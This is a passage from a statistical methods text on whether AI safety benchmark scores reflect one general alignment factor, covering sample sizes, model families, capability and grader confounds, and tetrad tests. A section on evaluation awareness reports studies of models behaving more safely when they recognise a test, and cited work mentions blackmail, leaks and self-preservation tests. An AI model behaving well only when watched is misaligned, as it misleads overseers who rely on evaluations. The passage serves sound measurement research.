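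The number of models needed falls steeply as the degrees of freedom increase. Four metrics give 2 degrees of freedom, which requires 3,488 models. Sixteen metrics give 104 degrees of freedom, and a test with 100 requires only 132 models. A study with many degrees of freedom can therefore have high power with a modest sample. For example, *Students' engagement with AI-supported learning* reports a power of 0.996 with 143 students and 267 degrees of freedom.

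A test with 2 degrees of freedom can be very uninformative. For example, Perez and colleagues fitted one factor to four questions about parents' weight, using answers from the caregivers of 116 girls. The RMSEA was 0.091, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.220, so the data were compatible with both a perfect fit and a very poor one.

With eight metrics, 134 independent models would give this test a power of only about 31%. That doesn't undermine the rejection of one factor in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, because the misfit in that study was far larger than the power calculation assumes, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Low power is mainly a problem for studies that fail to reject one factor.

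The method fails when a table has nearly as many metrics as models. The formula implies that about 43 models are enough for 37 metrics, but with so few models, chi-square is much too large even when the one-factor hypothesis is true. It should average 629, but Bartlett's standard small-sample correction implies an average above 900, so the test would nearly always reject the hypothesis. With 24 models and 37 metrics, maximum likelihood cannot run because it requires the logarithm of the correlation matrix's determinant, which is zero.

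A fixed RMSEA target also hides the effect of weak metrics. In the eight-test example, lowering the loadings to 0.4 brings the RMSEA of the wrong factor model below 0.05, so it would count as acceptable however many AI models the analyst added.

Testing one factor against a specific alternative avoids this problem and usually requires fewer models. In the eight-test example with loadings of 0.7, a test of whether one factor fits perfectly needs 133 independent models for 80% power. A direct comparison of one factor with two correlated factors needs only 51, because it tests for one specific departure rather than checking 20 restrictions at once. With loadings of 0.4, the comparison needs about 880 models, but it can at least detect the second factor given enough models.

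### Models from the same family

All of these numbers assume independent models. Counting versions of the same base model as separate cases, which *AI Cartography* calls pseudo-replication, overstates the evidence and gives the model families with the most entries too much influence on the factor structure.

A formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of the loss. If n models come in families of m, the effective sample size is:

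n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the share of a score's variance that lies between families instead of within them. Every model counts separately if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, all members of a family have the same score and the family counts as one model. With ρ = 0.6, 134 models in families of five count as 134/3.4, or about 39, models. The interval for a correlation of 0.54 then widens from 0.41–0.65 to 0.27–0.73.

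The loss can be larger when families differ a lot. If we treat each developer as a family, Petrova and Burden's published overall scores give a ρ of about 0.78, and by this formula their 24 models count as about nine.

Testing more models from the same families has a limited benefit, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of families divided by ρ. For 27 families with ρ = 0.6, the limit is 45. One model from a new developer therefore usually adds more information than several from a developer already in the table.

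The formula is only a rough guide for factor analysis because it applies to an average score, while factor analysis uses correlations, which depend on products of two scores. If both scores have a ρ of 0.6, the products for two models in the same family correlate at about 0.6², or 0.36. Using 0.36 in the formula gives 55 effective models instead of 39.

Even that figure assumes two metrics are related in the same way within families as between them. Developers with better safety training might do well on both refusal and over-refusal, while among versions of one developer's model, those that do better on one might do worse on the other. The correlation across all models would then mix two relationships, and only 27 families would provide evidence about the one between families.

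Unequal family sizes reduce the effective sample size further. The full list of 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* includes 36 of Alibaba's Qwen models. If 36 of the 134 models in the example belonged to one family and the rest were still in families of five, the effective sample size would fall from 39 to about 16.

Resampling whole families avoids having to choose a value for ρ:

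1. Assign every model to a family. If a model merges two families, treat them as one.
2. Draw families at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original table. Include all models from each family drawn, and include them twice if the family comes up twice.
3. Recompute the correlations, loadings and correlations between factors.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and use the middle 95% of the results for each quantity as its interval.

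The method becomes unreliable with few families, and nine developers are too few. It also works better for loadings than for fit statistics or factor counts, because repeated families make the data look more structured than they are.

A second check is to remove one model family at a time and repeat the analysis. Suppose refusal and truthfulness are unrelated among 20 models, and a researcher adds a family of four models from one developer that score three standard deviations lower on both. The correlation among all 24 is 0.56. Removing the added family reduces it to 0, while removing any other family leaves it high. The four models' scores may be accurate, but a claim about AI models in general can't depend on one developer's models.

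### Planning a study

The table below lists how many independent models are needed for several purposes. The rows on estimating loadings come from Wolf and colleagues and MacCallum and colleagues, and the rows on counting factors come from Cosemans and colleagues. The rows on rejecting one factor are calculations for 80% power at the 5% significance level.

| Purpose | Metrics | Loadings | Independent models needed |
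|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a correlation of 0.54 to within about 0.1 | 2 | Any | 200 |
| Estimate loadings on one factor | 3 or 4 | 0.5 | 190 |
| Estimate loadings on one factor | 6 or 8 | 0.5 | 90 |
| Estimate loadings on three factors | 10 to 20 | 0.77 to 0.89 | 60 |
| Estimate loadings on three factors | 10 to 20 | 0.45 to 0.63 | 200 |
| Count three factors that correlate at 0.5 | 20 | 0.77 to 0.89 | 100 |
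| Count three factors that correlate at 0.5 | 20 | 0.45 to 0.63 | Well over 100 |
| Reject one factor if RMSEA is 0.08, with no named rival | 4 | Any | 3,488 |
| Reject one factor if RMSEA is 0.08, with no named rival | 8 | Any | 435 |
| Reject one factor if RMSEA is 0.08, with no named rival | About 16 | Any | 132 |
| Reject one factor in favour of two that correlate at 0.8 | 4 | 0.7 | 217 |
| Reject one factor in favour of two that correlate at 0.8 | 8 | 0.7 | 51 |
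| Reject one factor in favour of two that correlate at 0.8 | 8 | 0.5 | 311 |
| Reject one factor in favour of two that correlate at 0.9 | 8 | 0.7 | 162 |

The actual number of models needed is the number of independent models multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of models per family and ρ is the correlation between models in the same family. With families of five and ρ = 0.6, the 51 independent models are equivalent to about 173 actual models. The calculations for a specific alternative to the single-factor model rely on large-sample approximations, so if they give a small number, it is worth checking by simulation before relying on it.

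Simulation also lets the researcher include families, uneven loadings and any other feature of the planned study. *OpenWMB*, a paper on software for testing working memory, used the R package *simsem* for this purpose and took a common precaution, which is to run each simulation twice with different random seeds. For a one-factor claim, the procedure is:

1. Write down the rival in full. For example, four refusal tests and four honesty tests each load at 0.7 on their own factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.8.
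2. Generate scores for the planned number of models. To include families, make each factor value and each error the sum of a part that the whole family shares, with variance ρ, and a part unique to the model, with variance 1 − ρ. Then scale the errors to the size the loadings require.
3. Fit both one factor and the rival, and record whether the planned test rejects one factor.
4. Repeat 1,000 times. The share of rejections is the power. If it is 80%, the margin of error from the simulation is about 2.5 percentage points.
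5. Generate data in which one factor is true, with the same families, and count the rejections again. If there are more than 5%, raise the threshold until there are 5%, and recalculate the power.
6. Add families until the power is high enough, and repeat with a less extreme rival, such as factors that correlate at 0.9.

Step 5 matters because related models make chance patterns look statistically significant. Without it, a test could seem powerful only because it rejects the one-factor hypothesis too often when that hypothesis is true.

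### When there are too few models

A limited number of developers train their own models, so there may be too few models to reach some of the sample sizes in the table. In that case, improving the metrics is the most useful step. In the eight-test example, raising the loadings from 0.5 to 0.7 reduces the number of models needed from 311 to 51. If noise lowers a metric's loading, using more prompts can help. A metric with a true loading of 0.7 and a reliability of 0.51 has an observed loading of 0.5. Using about nine times as many prompts would raise its reliability to 0.9 and its observed loading to 0.66.

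Bayesian priors can rule out impossible estimates and stabilise the others, as they did for the prompt discriminations in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. But in a small sample, a prior can outweigh the data. Suppose the prior for a correlation is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 on Fisher's z scale. This prior carries as much weight as four models. With 24 models, it moves the interval for the correlation from 0.17–0.77 to 0.11–0.72. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 would carry as much weight as 25 models, more than the data. An analyst who uses a prior should therefore report how the result changes under a weaker one.

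It may also be enough to show the weaker claim that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Suppose the 24 models in the earlier example are equivalent to only nine independent models, and the 37 metrics have a mean correlation of 0.54. The interval for that mean is roughly 0.29 to 0.79, which is good evidence for the weaker claim. But nine independent models would be too few to distinguish one factor from two that correlate at 0.8.

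Researchers can also make new models by fine-tuning a base model in different ways. This adds rows easily, and the researchers know exactly how the models differ. But 50 variants of one base model still belong to one family, so correlations between their metrics reflect how fine-tuning changes that model, not how independently developed models differ.

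## Checking whether capability, developer or grader explains the correlations

A one-factor model can fit perfectly even when the factor is capability, a developer's training methods or a shared grader, so these explanations are hard to rule out. Each requires a different test.

### Capability

A partial correlation is the correlation between two metrics that remains after removing what a third variable predicts. For metrics x and y and capability c, the formula is:

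r_xy·c = (r_xy − r_xc r_yc) / √((1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²))

Suppose that refusal and truthfulness correlate at 0.54, and each correlates with capability at 0.70. Capability alone would make them correlate at 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, which leaves 0.05. Dividing that remainder by 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 gives a partial correlation of about 0.10.

That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.49 for 24 independent models. Controlling for an imperfect measure of capability also removes only part of capability's effect. If capability fully explained the correlation of 0.54, but the analyst's index of it had a reliability of 0.8, the partial correlation would be 0.19 instead of 0, and the analyst might mistake the remaining effect of capability for alignment.

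To check a whole table, the analyst removes the part of every metric that capability predicts and repeats the factor analysis on what is left. When Kearns removed the part of the reasoning scores that model size predicts, the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, and parallel analysis found six factors instead of five. Size therefore explained some of the dominant factor, but far from all of it.

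Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the first large comparison of safety benchmarks with capability. They tested 27 base models and 26 chat models. Each model's capability score was its position on the first principal component of 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, which explained 71% of the variance among the chat models. They then computed the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer. These are some of the results for chat models:

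| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
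| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study closely tracked capability, so capability could be mistaken for a general safety factor, depending on which benchmarks are included. Capability alone would make ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate at about 0.67, the product of their correlations with capability (0.82 × 0.81). But it would make ETHICS and the sycophancy test correlate at about −0.55, so it could not explain a positive correlation between them.

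How a behaviour is scored can affect a metric's correlation with capability as much as which behaviour is measured. Ren and colleagues measured how well models' confidence matched their accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The Brier score, which combines calibration with accuracy, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.201. Designing a metric to exclude capability can therefore work better than subtracting the effect of capability afterwards.

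In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. They gave each model a reason to state something false. To establish what the model believed, they then asked it about the same fact several times without that pressure. A judge model extracted the claim from each answer, and a program compared the claims. A model counted as lying if its answer under pressure contradicted its belief, and as inaccurate if that belief was false. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. The scoring could account for some of the negative correlation, because a model without a consistent belief couldn't count as lying, and larger models more often had consistent beliefs. Even so, using accuracy to measure honesty could give the wrong sign for its correlation with capability.

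Later studies also found that the relationship between safety and capability varies. Petrova and Burden's alignment factor correlates at 0.72 with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests AI agents' readiness to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative.

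Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, computed partial rank correlations between safety scores, adjusting for the average of two knowledge tests. Among 19 models, refusing or failing to complete harmful agent tasks still correlated at 0.72 with resisting jailbreaks, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled whole developers. The same agent test correlated at only 0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. This pattern suggests a narrow factor for harmful compliance more than a general alignment factor, although 19 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation between the agent test and avoiding blackmail.

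The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was −0.44 among the first 21 models and −0.16 in an expanded set of 40. The difference could be due to chance, so an adjustment for capability based on a small set of models may not apply to others.

### When adjusting for capability is a mistake

Whether an analyst should remove capability depends on what causes what. In the graphs below, an arrow means that one thing directly affects another.

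| Role | Graph | Effect of adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | refusal ← capability → honesty | Removes a correlation that alignment did not produce |
| Mediator | alignment training → capability → refusal and honesty | Removes part of the effect under study |
| Collider | refusal → user rating ← honesty | Creates a correlation that did not exist |

If capability is a confounder, adjusting for it is correct. More capable models may understand every test better. In the earlier example, the partial correlation of 0.10 would then leave little for alignment to explain.

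But alignment training could also work by raising capability. Training a model to foresee the consequences of its actions could improve its reasoning, and better reasoning could make it both refuse harmful requests and answer honestly. If so, the training might have produced much of the correlation of 0.54, and adjusting for capability would hide this. The partial correlation would be 0.10 either way, because its formula doesn't depend on which variable causes which.

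A high correlation with capability also doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is invalid. Ren and colleagues note in *Safetywashing* that if such a benchmark captures a real safety property, that property will probably improve in more capable models. They therefore advise researchers to prioritize problems that greater capability won't solve, but this doesn't imply that the improvement isn't real.

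An analyst can also account for an upstream cause without subtracting it from the scores. Kearns, for example, treated model size as a cause of the capability factors. Subtracting size would discard the real differences in capability that size produces.

A collider is a common effect of two variables, and adjusting for it can make the two correlate even if they are unrelated. Suppose refusal and honesty are unrelated, but users like both, so each correlates at 0.5 with users' ratings. If the analyst adjusts for the ratings as a measure of capability, the partial correlation between refusal and honesty is (0 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or −0.33. This is a reason to measure capability with tests of knowledge or reasoning instead of user ratings.

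Selecting cases can have the same effect as adjusting for a collider. If refusal and honesty are unrelated and normally distributed, and developers release only the half of their models with the highest combined scores, the two metrics will correlate at −0.47 among released models. A judge model that declines to mark some answers creates a similar problem. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined a quarter of the items in one task while another declined none. Rewording the judge's instructions could change whether it answered, so the items it did mark were not a random sample.

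The order of events can rule out some causal graphs. For example, safety training done after pretraining can't affect pretraining compute, so pretraining compute can't be a mediator or collider for that training. A capability test run on the finished model could be either. Pretraining compute is therefore often a safer adjustment variable, although adjusting for it still removes any alignment that comes from scale. Reporting both the raw and adjusted correlations, with the graph that justifies the adjustment, lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on the adjustment.

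### Developer and model family

To check whether differences between developers produce a correlation, the analyst can split it into two parts. The between-family correlation uses each model family's average scores. For the within-family correlation, the analyst subtracts the family average from each model's score and correlates what remains. With large families, the overall correlation is:

r = √(ρ_x ρ_y) × r_between + √((1 − ρ_x)(1 − ρ_y)) × r_within

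If ρ, the between-family share of variance, is 0.6 for both metrics, the overall correlation can be 0.54 even when the correlation is 0.9 between families and 0 within them. A developer then could not use refusal scores to predict which of its own models is more honest.

A gap this large can also occur in practice. *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (2026), a study of artificial training images, reported correlations for several quality scores both between and within seven benchmark families. One score's correlation was 0.677 between families but only 0.235 within them.

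Models in the same family differ less on a single factor than models from different families, so the within-family correlation can be lower even if that factor is the only cause. Suppose one factor fully explains the correlation of 0.54, 60% of the factor's variance lies between families, and the errors vary only within families. The within-family correlation would then be 0.32. A within-family correlation is evidence against a single factor only if it is well below the value that this restricted range predicts.

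Wang and colleagues measured how capability correlates with safety within each of six developers that had at least four models. Some correlations were positive and others negative, with averages of −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for about 34% of the variation in models' ranks on the blackmail and leak test and 57% on the jailbreak test. Developers' methods may therefore matter more than capability for these scores, although each developer contributed few models.

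*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested 10 models in 10 languages and found a correlation of −0.47 between general knowledge and the success rate of attacks. After subtracting each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. Models were therefore not especially easy to attack in languages where their general knowledge was unusually weak. This doesn't show whether more capable models are safer overall, because the subtraction removed the average differences between models.

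Measurement invariance is a stricter requirement, which is that the metrics relate to the factor in the same way in every group. For developer g, the one-factor model becomes:

X_i = τ_ig + λ_ig η + ε_i

The intercept τ (tau) is the expected score of a model at η = 0. The analyst standardizes across all models, not within each developer, and then fits a series of increasingly strict models:

| Level | What must be equal across developers | What it supports |
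|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which metrics depend on the factor | The structure is the same |
| Metric | Also the loadings | The factor has the same relationship to each metric |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Developers' average positions on the factor are comparable |
| Uniqueness | Also the error variances | The metrics are equally precise for every developer |

Unequal loadings are the most serious problem for a one-factor claim. If refusal loads on the factor at 0.9 for one developer's models and 0.2 for another's, the factor doesn't mean the same thing for both. Unequal intercepts are less serious, but they can make comparisons of developers' factor scores misleading. For example, a developer that adds a separate filter for harmful requests might raise refusal without changing how refusal relates to the factor.

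At each level, the analyst checks how much the added restrictions raise chi-square. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) applied this check to a survey of people's fears about AI in three areas of use. Requiring equal loadings added 16 restrictions and raised chi-square by 26.2, just below the 5% threshold of 26.3. Requiring equal intercepts as well added another 16 restrictions and raised chi-square by a further 32.6, so the researchers rejected full scalar invariance.

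This test needs many models from each developer, and the factor model must fit within each group before the groups can be compared. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) never reached the group comparison because no model of human personality fitted the language models' answers acceptably.

A less demanding check is to leave out one developer at a time, repeat the factor analysis, and compare the loadings using Tucker's congruence coefficient:

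φ = Σ λ_i λ′_i / √(Σ λ_i² × Σ λ′_i²)

Here λ′_i are the loadings from the repeated analysis. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* repeated its analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer's models each time. In 13 of the repeats, all five factors had a congruence of at least 0.90 with the originals, but removing OpenAI's four models reduced one factor's congruence to 0.61.

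High congruence is weak evidence for a single general factor, because any two sets of positive loadings tend to have high congruence. For example, loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have a congruence of 0.96 with the same values in reverse order. Comparing congruence with chance is more useful when there are several factors. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports a congruence of at least 0.92 for three factors across three base models, compared with a 95th percentile of 0.58 for random data.

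### Grader and test format

Judge models can differ greatly in strictness. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that switching judges changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in safety ratings on one benchmark.

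A judge creates correlations by favouring some models over others on every behaviour, perhaps because of their writing style. Strictness alone doesn't create a factor. If one judge marks every model and takes the same number of points off each score, standardizing the scores removes the deduction.

A multitrait-multimethod design can separate that effect from a real relationship between behaviours. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed it in 1959 for psychological tests. Every grader marks every behaviour for every AI model, and the analyst compares three kinds of correlation. In the table, each score loads 0.7 on its behaviour. Where there is a grader effect, the score also loads 0.6 on its grader's general impression of the model. The graders' impressions are independent.

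| Pair of scores | One property, no grader effect | Unrelated behaviours, grader effect | Behaviours that correlate at 0.4, grader effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour, different graders | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Different behaviours, same grader | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Different behaviours, different graders | 0.49 | 0 | 0.20 |

A study with one grader provides only the middle row. The highest correlation in that row, 0.56, is between behaviours whose true correlation is only 0.4. The bottom row excludes the grader effect, and dividing it by the top row recovers the true correlation (0.20/0.49 ≈ 0.4).

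Campbell and Fiske required different graders' scores for the same behaviour to correlate clearly above zero, and more strongly than scores for different behaviours, whether those came from the same grader or different ones. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied these criteria to personality traits in AI-simulated users. Of 360 tests, 99% met the first requirement, but only 68% met all of them. The criteria are meant to show that traits are distinct, so correlations produced by a single property, with no grader effect, would fail them. A one-factor claim mainly depends on whether correlations between different behaviours stay high when different graders mark them.

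The graders must also be independent enough of each other. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that judge models from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. If two graders' impressions correlate at 0.5, unrelated behaviours in the example would correlate at 0.18 even if a different grader scored each one. Human markers or automatic checks are a better comparison than another version of the same judge.

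There is evidence that scoring methods affect correlations between benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* used a regression to predict how strongly pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks correlate, based on whether they share a concept and whether they share a scoring format. When the researchers distinguished only between judge-marked benchmarks and all others, sharing a format was associated with a correlation about 0.53 higher, while sharing a concept made almost no difference. But benchmark designers choose formats to suit their questions, so some of the effect may come from the kinds of questions that need a judge.

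Other evidence suggests that the grader need not be the main influence on the results. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found that the model under test accounted for more of the variation in safety scores than either the judge or the AI system that conducted the test. When Wang and colleagues used a different grader's measure of refusal on the agent test, the partial correlation between refusal and jailbreak resistance fell only from 0.72 to 0.67.

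The software around an AI model is also part of the test method. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), changing that software shifted one model's score on one benchmark by up to 47.5 percentage points, although the average effect was negligible. A multitrait-multimethod design should therefore vary the test setup as well as the grader.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. If some models recognize tests more often and behave better when they do, many of their safety scores could rise together even if they don't generally behave better outside tests.

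Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Of these, 24 distinguished test conversations from real ones better than chance, but none did as well as people. The researchers also gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. The models may therefore have been responding to any sign that their answer mattered, not specifically to a test.

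Awareness may also affect different metrics in opposite directions. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied one model, Qwen3-32B, and found that it complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its written reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its boundaries. Nayan and colleagues found that only one of 15 correlations between their different measures of awareness and its effects was significant. A single awareness score is therefore unlikely to capture everything an analyst would need to adjust for.

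A better check is to write two versions of every prompt, one that resembles a test and one that resembles ordinary use, and treat them as two methods in a multitrait-multimethod design. If awareness of being tested produces the general factor, refusal and honesty should correlate strongly in the test version and weakly in the ordinary version. Models whose refusal improves most from the ordinary version to the test version should also improve most in honesty. The ordinary version has to be convincing, or the models may recognize both as tests.

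Researchers can also try to suppress awareness inside a model by steering, which adds or subtracts a pattern in its internal activity. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in two models, and neither became more self-preserving. This is evidence that awareness wasn't hiding the behaviour in those models. However, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cautions that the steered pattern may overlap with patterns that control refusal directly, so a change in refusal after steering doesn't prove that awareness caused it.

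Awareness of being tested could be a mediator. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models trained to be more sycophantic became better at detecting signs of a test. If sycophancy increases awareness, and awareness changes the safety scores, adjusting for awareness would remove part of sycophancy's effect on those scores.

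## Testing the causal graph from correlations alone

The checks for capability, developer and grader need information from outside the table of scores. An analyst can test some causal claims from the scores alone, because different causal graphs imply different equations that the correlations must satisfy.

### The tetrad constraints

A causal graph can include latent nodes, which stand for unmeasured variables. In the one-factor graph, a single latent node has an arrow to every metric, and there are no arrows between metrics.

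The only route between two metrics in this graph runs through the factor, so r_ij = λ_i λ_j. With four metrics, there are three ways to split them into two pairs and multiply the pairs' correlations:

r_12 r_34 = (λ_1 λ_2)(λ_3 λ_4)

r_13 r_24 = (λ_1 λ_3)(λ_2 λ_4)

r_14 r_23 = (λ_1 λ_4)(λ_2 λ_3)

Each product contains the same four loadings, so all three are equal. The difference between any two products is a tetrad, and a one-factor graph makes every tetrad zero. If two of the three differences are zero, so is the third, which leaves two independent constraints.

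The table shows this check for the four metrics with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. In the last column, the loadings are the same, but refusal and truthfulness depend on one factor, resistance and correction depend on another, and the two factors correlate at 0.5.

| Pairs | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal–truthfulness and resistance–correction | 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024 | 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024 |
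| Refusal–resistance and truthfulness–correction | 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024 | 0.315 × 0.24 = 0.0756 |
| Refusal–correction and truthfulness–resistance | 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024 | 0.27 × 0.28 = 0.0756 |

The second factor halves every correlation between a metric in one pair and a metric in the other. The last two products each contain two of those correlations, so both fall to a quarter of their old value and remain equal.

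A tetrad test can detect a second factor only if at least two of the four metrics depend on it. Suppose refusal metrics correlate with one another at 0.64, as do honesty metrics, and each refusal metric correlates with each honesty metric at 0.32. Three refusal metrics and one honesty metric pass the test because all three products of correlations equal 0.64 × 0.32 = 0.2048. Two refusal metrics and two honesty metrics fail because the products are 0.4096, 0.1024 and 0.1024.

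### Testing whether the products differ

Sampling error makes the products differ slightly even when one factor is true. In 1928 the statistician John Wishart published a formula for the size of that error when scores are normally distributed. For the difference r_12 r_34 − r_13 r_24, if its true value is zero, the variance across samples of N models is approximately:

[D_14 D_23 (N + 1)/(N − 1) − D] / (N − 2)

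D is the determinant of the four metrics' correlation matrix, D_14 is 1 − r_14², and D_23 is 1 − r_23². The standard error is the square root of the variance.

In the two-factor example, the difference is 0.3024 − 0.0756 = 0.2268. If 24 independent models produced exactly those correlations, the standard error would be 0.16, and the difference would be too small to reject the one-factor hypothesis at the usual 5% level. With 100 models, the standard error would be 0.073, and the difference would be about three standard errors from zero.

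Testing every tetrad separately produces too many false positives. A table with 37 metrics has 66,045 sets of four and therefore 198,135 tetrad differences, so at the 5% level about 9,900 would look significant even if the one-factor model were true. Only 629 of the constraints are independent, which equals the model's degrees of freedom.

Kenneth Bollen and Kwok-fai Ting's confirmatory tetrad analysis, published in 1993, tests many constraints together. The analyst lists a non-redundant set of tetrads that the proposed graph makes zero, puts their observed values in a vector t, and computes:

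T = tᵀ V⁻¹ t

V is the estimated covariance matrix of those differences, which accounts for the metrics they share. If the graph is right and the sample is large, T follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each tetrad in the set. A version of the test does not require normally distributed scores. The one-factor graph for four metrics has two degrees of freedom, and the two-factor graph has one. The increase in T from adding the extra constraint therefore tests one graph against the other.

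The joint test doesn't solve the small-sample problem. For 37 metrics, V has 629 rows and columns, and an analyst cannot estimate it from a few dozen models.

### Searching for the graph

Confirmatory tetrad analysis needs a graph to test. Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2006), in *Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models*, developed a search that uses tetrads to find groups of metrics that share a latent cause. They assume that the graph has no causal loops and that:

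- once the direct causes of a variable are fixed, it is independent of every variable that it does not affect
- no metric affects a latent variable
- all effects are linear
- no correlation vanishes merely because separate effects happen to cancel

The central step is to show that two metrics do not share a latent parent, meaning a latent variable that directly affects both. Take three refusal tests and three honesty tests. The three refusal tests plus the first honesty test satisfy all the tetrad constraints, as do the three honesty tests plus the first refusal test. If two refusal tests and two honesty tests then violate a constraint, the first refusal test and the first honesty test cannot share a parent. The search uses this rule and two others for less tidy graphs:

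1. Link every pair of metrics, then remove the link if they are uncorrelated or become uncorrelated after adjusting for a third metric.
2. Remove the link between any two metrics that one of the rules shows to have no common parent.
3. Give a latent parent to each largest possible group in which every metric is still linked to every other.
4. Mark pairs of metrics that might affect each other directly.
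5. Discard metrics with several latent parents, one metric from each marked pair, and metrics that break the remaining constraints.
6. Keep only the latent variables that still have at least three metrics.

The output is a set of "pure" clusters, in which each metric depends on one latent variable and on no other metric. A second stage looks for causal relations between the latent variables. Silva and colleagues proved that the search gives correct information as the sample grows without limit, except that one metric in each group of correlated metrics may not be an effect of the latent variable above it.

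*Causal clustering for 1 factor measurement models* (Kummerfeld and Ramsey, 2016) introduced FindOneFactorClusters, a faster algorithm that can handle more metrics. It first looks for pure triples, which are sets of three metrics that satisfy the tetrad constraints when combined with any fourth metric in the table. It then grows each triple by adding metrics that also form pure triples with its members. Finally, it keeps the largest cluster, removes any clusters that overlap it, and repeats. If one factor explains everything, the algorithm should return a single cluster containing every metric. For the six refusal and honesty tests, it should return two clusters.

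*FOFC*, the Tetrad software's manual page for this algorithm, warns that the algorithm needs continuous or nearly continuous scores and an adequate sample. It also lists weak loadings and highly correlated factors as problems, and both are likely in safety data. In the earlier example of refusal and honesty tests with loadings of 0.7 and factors that correlate at 0.8, the largest tetrad difference is 0.086. A single test at the 5% level would detect this difference about a third of the time with 100 independent models and about a tenth of the time with 24. Since the algorithm treats a constraint as satisfied unless a test rejects it, it tends to merge distinct factors into one cluster when the sample is small.

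Small samples can also break up a real cluster. With 37 metrics, a pure triple has to pass the test with each of the 34 others. If the tests were independent and run at the 5% level, a pure triple would pass all 34 only 17% of the time. A significance level of 0.1% would raise that to 97%, but it would also make real violations harder to detect. An analyst should therefore report the clusters at several significance levels and check whether they still appear after resampling whole model families.

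Even with a perfect sample, the algorithm can find no clusters when there is a general factor. Suppose three refusal tests each load at 0.6 on a general factor, and at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on a refusal factor. When they are combined with an honesty test that loads at 0.6 on the general factor, the three products of correlations are 0.216, 0.173 and 0.158. These differ, so the triple isn't pure. If every behaviour has a similar structure, the algorithm finds no clusters. *Causal Clustering for 2-Factor Measurement Models* (Kummerfeld, Ramsey and colleagues, 2014) extends the approach to metrics with two latent parents, which suits this case better.

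### Graphs that imply the same correlations

A failed tetrad test refutes the one-factor graph but doesn't show which graph should replace it. Silva and colleagues give an example in which four metrics with two correlated latent causes satisfy the same constraints as four metrics with one latent cause and a direct effect between two of them. In the two-factor example above, refusal and truthfulness might share a second factor, or training a model to refuse might also have made it more truthful.

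Several causal graphs can also pass every test. Suppose safety training raises an alignment factor that affects refusal, truthfulness and resistance, while correction depends directly on the training and not on the factor. All the tetrads are still zero, because the effect of training on correction only changes correction's correlations with the other three metrics in the same proportion. But raising the factor by some other means would not change correction.

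Two theories from intelligence research go further, because they reproduce one-factor correlations without any single cause.

### Thomson's overlapping causes

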